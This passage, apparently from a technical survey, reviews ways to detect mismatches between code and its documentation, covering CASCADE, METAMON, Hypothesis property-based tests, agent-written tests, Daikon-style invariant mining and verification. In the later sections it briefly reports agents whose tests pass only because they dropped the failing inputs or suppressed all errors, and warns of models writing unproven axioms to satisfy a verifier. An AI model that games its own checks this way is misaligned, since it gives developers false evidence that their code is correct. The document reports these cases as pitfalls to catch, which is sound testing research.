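- Joining those lists gives back the five items. The real code passes.
- A size of −1 raises ValueError. The real code fails.

If the model writes the usual slicing expression and adds a check that `size` is positive, the new code would fail the first test and pass the other two. CASCADE would then report the ValueError sentence but miss the word "exactly". If the model instead writes code that drops the incomplete last list, so that every list has exactly `size` items, the new code would pass the first and third tests but fail the second, which the real code passes. CASCADE would then report nothing. The docstring contradicts itself, because no function can return lists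 of two that join to give five items, but CASCADE treats the contradiction as a fault in the regenerated code.

### How many mismatches CASCADE finds

To measure accuracy, Kiecker and colleagues looked for commits in which developers had corrected a false statement in a method's Javadoc without changing the method. They read 4,474 commits from 28 Java projects and found 107 methods whose documentation had been corrected this way, 71 of which they could still compile and run. The versions of these methods before the corrections were the inconsistent examples. The 814 consistent examples were the 71 corrected versions and 743 other documented methods from the same classes.

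The researchers assumed that those 743 were consistent because the developers had left them alone when correcting a neighbouring method. Some are probably inconsistent, since Xu and colleagues found errors in at least 11% of the documented functions they sampled. CASCADE's 31 false alarms on the 814 consistent examples may therefore include a few real inconsistencies.

The table compares CASCADE with other checkers on a balanced set and on one where a tenth of the examples were inconsistent. Recall is the same on both sets because they contain the same 71 inconsistent examples. For the direct question, GPT-4.1-mini received the whole class and was asked whether the text and code were consistent.

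| Checker | Recall | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, a tenth inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE with GPT-4.1-mini | 21% | 88% | 39% |
| Direct question to GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 55% | 20% |
| C4RLLaMA, one line at a time | 41% | 53% | 13% |
| DocChecker, one line at a time | 96% | 49% | 10% |

CASCADE was the most precise, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the mismatches. The direct question found about twice as many as CASCADE did, but at the lower base rate four out of five of its alarms were false, compared with three out of five for CASCADE. DocChecker flagged almost everything, including nearly every corrected version of the methods whose errors it had flagged, so it was not responding to the errors themselves. CASCADE correctly stopped flagging 87% of the mismatches it had detected once they were corrected.

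Kiecker and colleagues also measured the effect of each condition on the balanced set.

| Condition for reporting a mismatch | Real mismatches | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real code | 41 | 27 | 60% | 59% |
| The regenerated code also passes that test | 17 | 3 | 85% | 24% |
| No other test passes on the real code and fails on the regenerated code | 15 | 2 | 88% | 21% |

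The two added conditions removed 25 of the 27 false alarms but also 26 of the 41 real mismatches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the documents are wrong. If only a tenth were, reporting every failing test would give a precision of about 15%, and few developers would keep reading the alarms. In a project with much worse documentation, reporting every failing test might be preferable because it finds nearly three times as many errors.

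Generating several new versions of the code might preserve more of the real detections. ConVerTest, a tool by Taherkhani and colleagues, does this. It runs every generated test on every generated program and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs in the group, then takes a program from the best group and keeps the tests that program passes. This raised the share of valid tests to between 84% and 91%, while keeping 89% to 96% of the valid ones. However, the descriptions in these benchmarks agree with their trusted solutions. A docstring with a false sentence may divide the programs into groups that each satisfy a different part of it.

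### Mismatches in active projects

Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on current projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with the weaker and cheaper GPT-4o-mini. They list results for nine projects with 7,756 documented functions in total. The tool raised 74 alarms, of which 30 (41%) were real mismatches. The researchers considered 17 of these too minor to report. They reported the other 13, which nobody had documented before, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

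The researchers checked 34 projects, so the overall precision may be lower if the other 25 produced false alarms. The tool raised alarms on fewer than 1% of the functions in the nine projects. If documentation errors are about as common in those projects as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the tool missed most of them.

Some of the mismatches were bugs in the code. Bogus, a C# library that generates artificial data, has a method for choosing a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum. When CASCADE's tests used minimums close to the largest number the type can hold, a rounding error made the method crash. The documentation correctly described what the method was supposed to do.

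CASCADE can also expose an omission if readers would make an assumption about the missing information. In RustQuant, a library for financial calculations, the documentation of `set_value` described setting a value but not what the function returned. The generated tests checked for the new value, but the function returned the difference between the new and old values.

### Starting from the code instead

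*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) generates tests from the code instead of the documentation. EvoSuite creates the tests and records the program's actual results, and a language model then judges whether each result agrees with the Javadoc. The model doesn't see the code, so it only has to assess one input and one output at a time.

In one example, the researchers inserted a bug into a Commons Lang method that extracts the package name from a class's full name. For "line.separator", the faulty method returned "ine" instead of "line". EvoSuite recorded "ine" as the expected result, and the model had to detect the conflict with the Javadoc.

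METAMON prompts the model to classify the test as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the text. It then reverses the test, so that the result must *not* be "ine", and prompts the model again. A model that understands the text should give opposite answers. METAMON runs both prompts five times and combines the answers into a score from −1 to 1. Without the reversed test, low scores identified mismatches no better than guessing.

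Lee and colleagues evaluated this with GPT-3.5 on 9,482 pairs of tests and Javadoc comments. Half the tests recorded wrong behaviour that the researchers had introduced by altering the code. Treating every score of −0.1 or lower as a mismatch gave 72% precision and 48% recall. If a tenth of the pairs were inconsistent, precision would fall to about 22% at the same error rates. Most pairs scored zero, often because the Javadoc was too vague to settle the question. In 21 cases the model confidently accepted a wrong result, and 16 of those were reasoning errors, such as ranking one half below one third. GPT-4 did better on the same questions.

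METAMON records real results, so a misread comment can't produce a wrong expected output. But EvoSuite chooses inputs to execute as much of the code as possible, without regard to the text. `chunk` has only one line of code after its docstring, and splitting two items with a size of 1 executes it. A generator that stopped there would never test a short last list. METAMON also discards tests that expect an exception, so it would not check a sentence like the one about ValueError.

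### Errors that generated tests miss

Many mismatches go undetected because the tests don't compile. In CASCADE, this was usually because the tests used nonexistent functions or fields, or didn't handle exceptions that Java requires callers to handle. Kang and colleagues ignored tests that didn't compile. CASCADE reports nothing when it can't repair them, so a developer can't distinguish this from a document whose tests all passed. A checker should list the claims for which no test ran, so that someone can check them another way.

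A model may also overlook a claim in the document. In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026), a tool extracted restrictions on inputs from the documentation of Python libraries. For 142 of the 360 functions the researchers checked by hand, the tool missed at least one restriction or got one wrong.

Even when a test covers the right claim, it may use the wrong input. To test "exactly size elements", a model could split four items with a size of 2, six with a size of 3 and nine with a size of 3. All three tests would pass because the items divide evenly. Counting how many lines the tests execute does not reveal this problem. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the tests that models wrote from descriptions executed between 96% and 99% of the lines on average but missed about three-quarters of the faults.

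Generated tests can miss faults even when their inputs are good, because their expected results can be wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the tests they wrote detected at most about 30% of the faults.

Regenerating the code can't correct an assumption that the tests and the new code share. Such assumptions caused both of CASCADE's false alarms on the balanced set and most of those in active projects. For example, some documentation did not specify which exception a method throws for invalid input. The real code threw a reasonable one, but the model used a different one in both the test and the new code, so their agreement looked like confirmation.

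The published results for document testing, CASCADE and METAMON all come from older or smaller models. Stronger models will probably write fewer tests that don't compile or are based on a misreading of a clear sentence. Shared assumptions may be harder to remove, because a vague sentence gives a stronger model no more information about what its author meant. Liang and colleagues note that a second source of information adds different evidence even if the same model examines it. For a docstring, that source could be an answer from the author or the code that calls the function, which may show which exception its callers expect.

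## Testing documented properties on many inputs

The claim "exactly size elements" applies to every list and every positive size, but a single generated test uses only one of each and can easily miss the error. A property-based test consists of a general rule, called a property, which a tool checks on many generated inputs. This suits documentation because most sentences about behaviour are already general rules.

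### From a sentence to a small failing input

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents a tool of this kind for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property as a function that returns true or false, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the list". QuickCheck runs the function on 100 random inputs and prints the first that makes it false. Claessen and Hughes intended properties to also serve as documentation that a computer can check. To show what happens when a property is wrong, they misstated the rule for reversing two joined lists, and QuickCheck found a counterexample on its first attempt.

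A property-based test checks samples of the statement

for every input x, if pre(x) is true, then P(x, f(x)) is true,

where f is the program, pre is the precondition and P is the rule that connects input and output. The test needs a generator, which produces inputs that satisfy the precondition, and an oracle, which evaluates P.

Python programmers usually write such tests with a library called Hypothesis. Three of the claims in the `chunk` docstring become these tests:

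```python
import pytest
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

any_list = st.lists(st.integers())
positive = st.integers(min_value=1)

@given(any_list, positive)
def test_exact_length(items, size):
    assert all(len(piece) == size for piece in chunk(items, size))

@given(any_list, positive)
def test_joining(items, size):
    assert [x for piece in chunk(items, size) for x in piece] == items

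@given(any_list, st.integers(max_value=0))
def test_error(items, size):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        chunk(items, size)
```

The first test fails. Suppose the first failing input is `items=[17, -4, 8]` with `size=5`. Hypothesis then shrinks this input, meaning it looks for a simpler one that still fails. According to Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference*, lists shrink by losing elements and integers shrink towards zero. Hypothesis tries changes like these and keeps those that still make the test fail, until it reaches `items=[0]` and `size=2`. It can't reduce the size to 1, because one item then fills one list exactly and the test passes. A developer can see the mistake in the docstring much faster from the shrunken input than from a list of thirty random numbers.

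The third test fails too, and shrinks to `items=[]` and `size=-1`, because a size of 0 does raise ValueError.

The second test passes only because its generator produces no inputs that violate the documented precondition. If the generator also produced negative sizes, Hypothesis would report a false alarm with `items=[0]` and `size=-1`.

Shrinking has to respect the precondition too. Hypothesis' *Integrated vs type based shrinking* describes a test meant only for even numbers. A shrinker that uses only the input's type, integer, may replace an even number with 1, and the test then fails for an irrelevant reason. With `chunk`, such a shrinker could reduce a size of 2 to 0 and report a ValueError instead of the short list. Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking only to values that the generator could have produced.

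### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a claim is false for a fraction p of the inputs that the generator produces. One input misses the error with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If a claim is false for 1% of the generated inputs, a run of 100 misses the error 37% of the time, and it takes 299 inputs to bring that below 5%. A claim that is false for more than about 3% of the generated inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 100, so a pass is good evidence against errors that common but almost no evidence against an error that affects one input in a million.

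Raising n is a slow way to find rare errors, and changing the generator often works much better. Suppose someone revises the `chunk` docstring to say that the last list always has fewer than `size` elements. This is false whenever the size divides the number of items. If the generator makes lists of ten items and picks sizes evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, only the sizes 1, 2, 5 and 10 reveal the error. A hundred inputs would miss it 99.96% of the time, and 100,000 inputs would miss it 67% of the time. If the sizes run from 1 to 10, p rises to 0.4, and ten inputs would miss the error only 0.6% of the time.

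A precondition can skew test inputs toward trivial cases without anyone noticing. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an element into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so in one run 49 of the 100 remaining lists were empty and 32 had one element. That left 19 inputs that could have exposed a fault that appears only in longer lists. Claessen and Hughes recommend counting the trivial cases and writing a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

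### Which sentences give a rule

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write tests for ten programs, including databases, compilers and system software. They then used a language model to classify 500 of the tests by the kind of rule each one checked. A second model's labels matched the first's on 82% of a sample. The table gives the share of tests that checked each kind of rule. The Wald and `chunk` examples come from other sources.

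| Kind of rule | Documented statement | What the test checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on one output | A NumPy function draws samples from a Wald distribution | No sample is negative | 47.5% |
| A relation between two runs | In a job schedule, `@weekly` means the same as `0 0 * * 0` | Both lines produce the same times | 21.3% |
| Agreement with another program or function | PostgreSQL's `nth_value` returns the value in the nth row of a group | It equals the nth element of an array that another function builds from the same rows | 19.3% |
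| Rejection of invalid input | `chunk` raises ValueError if size is not positive | Every size of 0 or less raises it | 6.1% |
| Inverse operations | Joining the lists from `chunk` gives back the items | Splitting and then joining changes nothing | 3.5% |

Most of the remaining tests checked only that the program did not crash.

The other program can be much simpler than the one under test. For `chunk`, it could be a loop that adds one item at a time and starts a new list whenever the current one is full. This is slower but easier to check by eye. For cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs at set times, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual page. The manual allows `*/2` in the day-of-week field, which selects every second day from Sunday. The model and cronie gave different results for this line, because cronie's own listing included a run at midnight on Monday.

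A property, like any postcondition, can be true and still check very little. For example, "no list has more than `size` elements" is true of `chunk`, but it would also be true of a function that always returned an empty list.

Some sentences, such as statements of purpose, give no rule to test. "Efficiently splits items" might support a speed test, but only after somebody decides how fast counts as efficient. A sentence that states the result for one input can be turned into a doctest, but not a property.

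Even so, documentation is the main source of rules. Of the tests that Naziri and colleagues examined, 78% checked a property stated in documentation and 14% checked one stated in code. In *PROGRESS* (2026), which also had models generate properties, 40.9% of the rules were based on documentation alone and another 30.5% on documentation together with the method. More of the tests in that experiment were invalid when the models did not have the body of the method, which is a reason for agents to read the code.

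An agent that reads the code may copy the code's behaviour into the rule, as can happen with single generated tests. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having the agent write its first rules from the specification alone. The agent may open the code only afterwards, to look for inputs that might break those rules. The specification of a photo-sharing application, for example, said that following a public account takes effect immediately. The agent tested this rule for six possible histories between two users. The rule failed for one, in which a follow request was still pending from when the account had been private.

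Across 25 applications that coding agents had built, this method found 126 likely bugs with 566 tests. An agent that took its rules from the code found 113 with 1,384 tests, and only 70 bugs were found by both. The bugs that only this method found were more often violations of the specification, the kind of disagreement a documentation checker is meant to find. The two agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so the order of work may not explain all of the difference.

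### How well agents write and run the tests

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) gave models the documentation of 40 Python functions and asked for tests. At best, about 42% of the tests ran without error and passed. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by letting an agent run and revise its tests. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties and writes Hypothesis tests for them. Its instructions limit it to properties explicitly claimed in a docstring or comment, or by the way other code uses the module. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure happens again, whether a real caller could pass that input, and whether the property is really claimed. If any check fails, it revises the test.

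Maaz and colleagues ran the agent, with Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 popular Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. They reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). They would have sent 32% to the developers. A model then scored all the reports against a stricter list of criteria. Of the 21 that received full marks, 18 (86%) were valid.

The 56% is probably a little too high for the full set, because the researchers drew their sample from the four-fifths of reports that a model had rated best. Validity was also hard to judge. Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

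One of the valid reports concerned `slice_dictionary`, which is similar to `chunk`. The function, from a library for Amazon's cloud services, splits a dictionary (a table of names and values) into smaller ones. The agent tested whether merging the pieces gives back the original. Hypothesis shrank the failure to a dictionary with two entries and a piece size of 1, for which the function returned the first entry twice because it started again from the beginning of the dictionary for every piece. The developers accepted a correction.

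Because nobody knows how many bugs those 100 packages contain, the experiment can't show how many the agent missed. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PBT-Bench* by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that violated the documentation, that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger, and that the libraries' existing tests did not catch. When the models were told to write properties from the documentation, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average recall of 83.4%. Shukla and colleagues later ran their agent on the same benchmark with the newer Claude Opus 5, and it found 321 of the bugs (88%).

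These rates are far above the 21% recall of CASCADE, the tool that regenerates code to confirm its tests, but the two experiments are not comparable because Jing and colleagues selected bugs that a property-based test could in principle find and used stronger models. Their recall also counts a bug as found if one test detected it, no matter how many other tests raised false alarms.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on recall. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked only for a test that would expose a fault, it usually stopped after finding one, and its recall was 39%. When it was asked to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, recall rose to about 81%. Adding a list of useful kinds of property made almost no difference for this model, though it helped some weaker ones. An agent that checks documentation should therefore be told to test every claim and keep going after the first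 failure.

Jing and colleagues examined a sample of bugs that the models had missed when told to write properties, and found that poor input generators caused 62% of the misses. In half of these, the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. For example, one test by Sonnet 4.6 threw away every case in which two values were equal, which was the condition that triggered the bug. In the other half, the test drew values from the wrong range. DeepSeek V3.2 picked expiry times for a cache from all possible integers, so its test had almost no chance of hitting the exact second at which the program went wrong.

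An agent can also find inputs that reveal a failure and then exclude them from its test. In Naziri and colleagues' study, an agent noticed that a PyTorch function failed when a call gave it no dimensions to rearrange. The agent reported this, but its final test passed because it no longer generated such calls. Anyone who kept only that test would have lost the evidence. The agent should keep its reports and list every input it excludes, with a reason.

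Some tests pass because they cannot fail. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe one in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, their later account of the project. The test passed because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that suppressed errors. When the agent noticed and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* offers a systematic way to catch such tests. A model writes altered versions of the function that break the property. For the property "joining gives back items", one altered version could drop the last item. The test then runs on the altered versions, and if it passes on all of them, its pass on the real function is no evidence that the property holds.

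Planting faults in a program can also show how much property-based tests add to existing tests. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), property-based tests of four modules detected only 3 of 366 planted faults that the hand-written tests had missed. The property-based tests did detect 6 to 33 times as many faults per test as the hand-written ones. Property-based tests may therefore detect few additional faults in a well-tested library but many in a newly generated one with few tests.

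### Bugs in databases, compilers and other programs

Python functions are easy to test because a test can call them directly. Naziri and colleagues tested whether the method also works for programs that read text in their own language, such as database queries or C code. They adapted Maaz and colleagues' agent to ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and the engines that run language models. For databases, system software and compilers, they added short pieces of code that start the program and return its output, each of which took about half an hour to write.

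Running Claude Opus 5 on 742 features of these programs led to 180 bug reports. The developers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones, with at least one in every program. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, unhandled errors or programs that never finished. In the other 156, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result, so a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed them. For example, the manual for the database ArangoDB describes a function that replaces every occurrence of one text with another. Given an empty text, the function returned null and a warning instead of an empty text.

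The low rejection rate depends on heavy filtering. When two of the researchers classified 30 raw test failures by hand, only 9 (30%) were real bugs. A model discarded false alarms and merged duplicates, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before anything reached a developer. A team that sent every failing test to its developers should expect closer to 30% of the reports to be real bugs.

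### Behaviour that the output does not show

A property-based test can check only observable behavior. For example, the manual page for cronie's job files explains which lines are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it parsed each line. If it parsed a job as a setting, its normal output might look the same.

The agent got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. If cronie treats the last line as one more setting, the file is over the limit and cronie rejects it. If the line counts as a job, the file is valid. The test works, but it relies on a limit unrelated to the claim, and an agent that didn't know about the limit could not have written the test.

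Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that reveal a program's internal decisions, though they did not try this. For a docstring about stored data, a probe could be as simple as reading the variable after each call. The pandas docstring about recording every successful use of a calculation engine makes such a claim, which a test of returned values alone could not check. Where no probe is practical, the checker should list the claim as untested.

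A test can also miss behaviour that it could have observed. The PostgreSQL test in the table discards every query that the server rejects, because some generated queries may be invalid. It therefore cannot detect when the server rejects a valid query.

### Deciding whether the code or the text is wrong

In PBT-Bench, Jing and colleagues planted each bug in the code and left the documentation unchanged, so they knew in advance that the code was at fault. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed on the altered library and passed once they removed that bug.

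With real software, the researchers had to judge whether each failure was a real bug. Naziri and colleagues counted a failure as real if the program violated its documentation, had a security defect, or disagreed with another program that was supposed to behave the same way. They excluded tests that expected something the documentation left open. This approach assumes the documentation is correct, and the developers' replies show whether they agree. For their later reports, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review each serious bug, at an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any bug that one of the experts was uncertain about. The researchers also checked the remaining bugs themselves before filing them, and treated the developers as the final authority.

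The developers sometimes said the program was right. The agent tested whether a function in dateutil, a Python library for dates, always places Easter on a Sunday. With one option, it returned a Friday for the year 2480. The developers replied that this was intended, because the option uses the older Julian calendar, but acknowledged that it was confusing. The bug report was a false alarm, but somebody checking the documentation would have good reason to add a sentence about the calendar. In another case, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict`, from the library Requests, to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and because it was built on one. The developers had already said that it was not meant to.

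A specification written before the code can show which of two conflicting behaviors is intended. Shukla and colleagues describe a chat application in which members with a certain permission can remove others. The code implemented this rule twice, once for showing the "kick" button and once for carrying out the removal. For two members of equal rank, the button was hidden but the removal worked. A test derived from the code could detect only that the two copies disagreed, and the agent that wrote the test proposed changing the wrong one. The specification allows members to remove others of equal rank, so the copy that controlled the button was wrong.

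A docstring that a model wrote from finished code is not an authority on what the program should do, because nobody wrote it to record that intent. When a property taken from such a docstring fails, it is safest to assume at first that the docstring is wrong, but the developer should see the shrunk failing input before anyone corrects the text.

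## Mining specifications from runs and proving them

Specification mining starts from the program, whereas generated tests and properties start from the documentation. A tool infers rules that the program seems to obey, and a person or a model compares those rules with the documentation. An invariant is a rule that is always true at a given point in a program. A limited number of runs can't establish that a rule is always true, so researchers call mined rules "likely invariants".

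### How Daikon finds rules

Daikon is the most widely used tool of this kind. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe how it works:

1. Daikon adds instructions to the program that record the values of its variables whenever a function starts or returns. The user then runs the program, often on its existing tests.
2. Daikon has a list of 75 kinds of rule, such as "x is never zero", "x is at most y" and "this list is sorted". It fills in each one with the recorded variables.
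3. It checks every rule against the recorded values and deletes the rule as soon as one of them contradicts it.
4. It reports the remaining rules, except those that follow from other rules and those that could easily have held by chance.

Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a small Java class that stores a stack in a fixed-size array. Daikon reported that the method `isFull` returns true exactly when the top element is in the array's last position. This supports the method's comment, "Return true if full".

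Daikon's user manual (2025) lists Java, C, C++ and several other languages as supported, but not Python. The same procedure is still easy to follow by hand for `chunk`. Suppose the recorded runs split four items with a size of 2, six with a size of 3, and six with a size of 2.

| Candidate rule | After the three runs | True for every positive size? |
|---|---|---|
| `size` is 2 | Deleted because of the second run | No |
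| The result contains two lists | Deleted because of the third run | No |
| No inner list is empty | Reported | Yes |
| `size` is at least 2 | Reported | No |
| Every inner list has `size` elements | Reported | No |

The last rule is the same false claim the docstring makes, so anyone who compared the mined rules with the docstring would think the claim was confirmed. A single run with five items and a size of 2 would have eliminated the rule.

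The filter for chance results doesn't prevent this. It estimates how likely a rule would be to hold if the values were random. For example, if a variable takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often, three recorded values will all miss zero 73% of the time, so they would be weak evidence for a "never zero" rule. Forty-four values will all miss it less than 1% of the time, so a miner with a 1% threshold would report the rule. The filter might hide the false rule about `chunk` after three runs. But if a tester wrote a hundred calls and always chose round numbers, the rule would look well supported, because the calculation doesn't allow for the tester's habits.

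### Rules that describe the tests

Mined rules often describe the inputs as much as the program. In the stack example, Daikon reported that no element of the stack is ever null. Nothing in the class requires this; the tests just never put a null on the stack.

Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025), in *ClassInvGen*, found similar mistakes when they ran Daikon on nine common data structures. Daikon reported that the elements of a growable list are always in increasing order, because the tests had added numbers in that order. It also reported that the maximum size of a queue is always 10. The researchers had used a second set of tests to remove false rules, but those tests built the data structures in much the same way, and 7 of the 47 remaining rules were false.

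The variety of the values matters more than the number of lines executed, as with generated tests, but a false rule at least shows which values are missing. Ernst and colleagues point out that a rule like "x < 10" may mean that nobody tried a large number. It is worth turning a mined rule into a property-based test and looking for counterexamples before comparing the rule with the documentation.

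The same thing happens with real documentation. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes a statistical method in a Java mathematics library. Its documentation said that the method returns zero when rounding would make the result negative, but a faulty version could return about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. When the researchers left out the tests that reveal the fault, two miners reported that the result is never negative, which agreed with the documentation but was false for the faulty version.

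Contradictions are much stronger evidence than agreement. Even a single run that breaks a documented rule is a counterexample, provided that somebody translated the sentence correctly. So a checker should add the document's claims to the candidates instead of relying on the miner to produce them. This takes little extra work and can find errors that the existing tests miss. For example, a project's tests may already call `chunk` with five items and a size of 2 without checking the length of the last list.

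*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) presents LISA, a tool that uses a language model to derive rules from the documentation and then checks them against a reference version of the program. LISA also takes rules from Daikon and filters them against the documentation. According to the paper, neither set of rules reveals functional bugs without these checks.

### Asking a model to propose the rules

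Daikon's fixed list can't express rules that depend on a project's own methods. Arvan and colleagues' tool, Oca, uses a language model to generate candidates instead. For the start and end of each Java method, GPT-4.1-mini writes up to five rules as ordinary Java expressions. Oca discards those that don't compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the project's tests. It reports the rules that the tests evaluate at least once and never break.

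One method in Spring, a Java application framework, converts a collection into a single object. Oca found that if the collection already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged, which is the kind of rule a docstring should contain. Daikon reported only that the method does not alter one of the object's fields.

Evaluating an arbitrary expression can change the program's data or run forever. Oca therefore disables any rule that makes a passing test fail or that appears to have stopped the program. A side effect that no test detects can still distort the results.

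| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| False rules in a sample of 50 | 76% | 18% |
| Bugs exposed, out of 25 | 4 | 9 |
| Running time on 11 projects | 2,817 minutes | 566 minutes |
| Disk space | 827 GB | 27 GB |

A bug counted as exposed if a rule held in the ordinary tests, failed in the test that reveals the bug, and held again after the developers fixed the program. Oca's model calls cost about $55. For three of the six projects in the sample, Daikon worked from only some of the runs because a full recording had failed. This may have let a few extra false rules survive, but it's unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points. But nearly one in five of Oca's rules was false, so they need further checks before anyone copies them into documentation.

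More tests can remove many of the false rules. Sun and colleagues' tool, ClassInvGen, has GPT-4o write both the rules for a C++ class and sequences of calls that might break them. Of the rules it wrote for the nine data structures, 77% passed the classes' existing unit tests. After ClassInvGen filtered the rules with its own calls, all the remaining rules passed, and the researchers found no errors when they read them.

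ClassInvGen was also given a harder test on Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. It proposed 56 rules for one of Z3's largest classes, and one of Z3's developers reviewed them. Of the 34 distinct rules, 11 were correct and useful, 5 were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, and only 2 were wrong. The useless ones included type checks that the compiler already makes. Someone writing documentation would have had to read all of the rules to find the 11 useful ones.

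Daikon has this problem too. Of the 40 correct rules it found for the data structures, 27 were that a pointer is never null and never changes, and another 6 were that a count is never negative. *SemLoc* (2026) measured how much such rules help in finding faulty lines in 809 programs. Daikon produced an average of 78 rules per program, compared with 3.4 from language models. The models' rules ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of the programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. In 451 of the programs, no failing test broke any of Daikon's rules.

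Models can also propose rules without seeing the code. Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, developed an approach for companies that don't want to send their code to an outside model. GPT-5.4 received a method's signature, its tests and the values recorded before and after each call, and from these it wrote a contract (a set of preconditions and postconditions). In one example, the tests for a bank deposit checked only the new balance. The recorded values also showed a checksum rising by 31 times the deposit, and the model included this in the contract.

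A program on the company's own computers then checked each contract in two ways. The contract had to allow every recorded run, which prevents the model from adding a precondition that excludes inconvenient inputs. It also had to agree with the code in every execution up to a fixed limit, here five repetitions of each loop. The model had up to three attempts to pass both checks.

Of 22 small tasks, 11 produced a contract that passed both checks, 7 of them on the first attempt. The other 11 failed, 9 because their contracts used features that the checking program did not support and 2 because they ran out of attempts. Some of the 11 passing contracts may be weak, because a contract that allows any result would pass both checks.

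### What a proof adds

Checking all executions up to a limit can miss an error that appears only beyond it. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition. For a positive size, the proof that joining the lists from `chunk` gives back `items` goes like this:

- Before there are any pieces, the joined result is empty, and so is `items[:0]`.
- Suppose that the first k pieces join to give `items[:k*size]`. The next piece starts at position k × `size`, exactly where the others stopped, so the first k + 1 pieces give `items[:(k+1)*size]`.
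- The pieces continue until they reach the end of the list, so together they give all of `items`.

The statement about the first k pieces is a loop invariant, meaning it stays true every time the program repeats a step. Verifiers, programs that check such proofs automatically, usually need a person or a model to supply loop invariants.

A similar attempt to prove "exactly size elements" fails at the last piece. If n items produce k pieces, the last piece has n − (k − 1) × `size` elements. This equals `size` only if `size` divides n evenly, so the failed proof shows which condition is missing from the docstring.

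In *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst passed Daikon's rules to ESC/Java, which checks Java code without running it. They used ten programs of roughly 100 to 800 lines. On average, ESC/Java could verify 95% of the rules, excluding redundant ones and those it could not express. Daikon also found 94% of the rules that ESC/Java needed. These results are much better than those in Arvan and colleagues' sample, where 76% of the rules were false, probably because Nimmer and Ernst used small programs and extended the weakest sets of tests.

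A verifier's result depends on its assumptions. ESC/Java ignores arithmetic overflow, so a rule it has verified can still fail for very large numbers. Some specification languages also let users write axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that one bad axiom can invalidate the whole proof. A model whose only goal is to satisfy the verifier could easily write one, so a documentation checker should report every axiom that a proof depends on. When a proof fails, the rule may still be true, because the verifier may have run out of time or lacked a loop invariant.

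Proofs also take a lot of preparation. To verify one function in a real program, the verifier needs specifications for the functions it calls and invariants for its loops. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models write all of these for C programs, starting with the functions that others depend on. A verifier checked each one, and the model had up to five chances to repair the ones that failed. With GPT-5, SpecSyn proved 1,022 of the 1,421 properties (72%) that the researchers had collected from open-source programs and benchmarks.

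### Proved rules that are too weak

The easiest rules to prove are often the least informative. For example, a model may write that a loop counter stays between 0 and the length of the list, which is true of most loops. Chen and colleagues observed that strong models may avoid complicated expressions to keep their specifications correct.

Ma and colleagues measured the precision and coverage of generated specifications on 50 C files for which people had written strong specifications. Preguss, an earlier tool, had a precision of 93.7%, so nearly all its rules were correct, but they covered only 30.7% of what the human specifications stated. SpecSyn had a precision of 96.7% and covered 75.9%.

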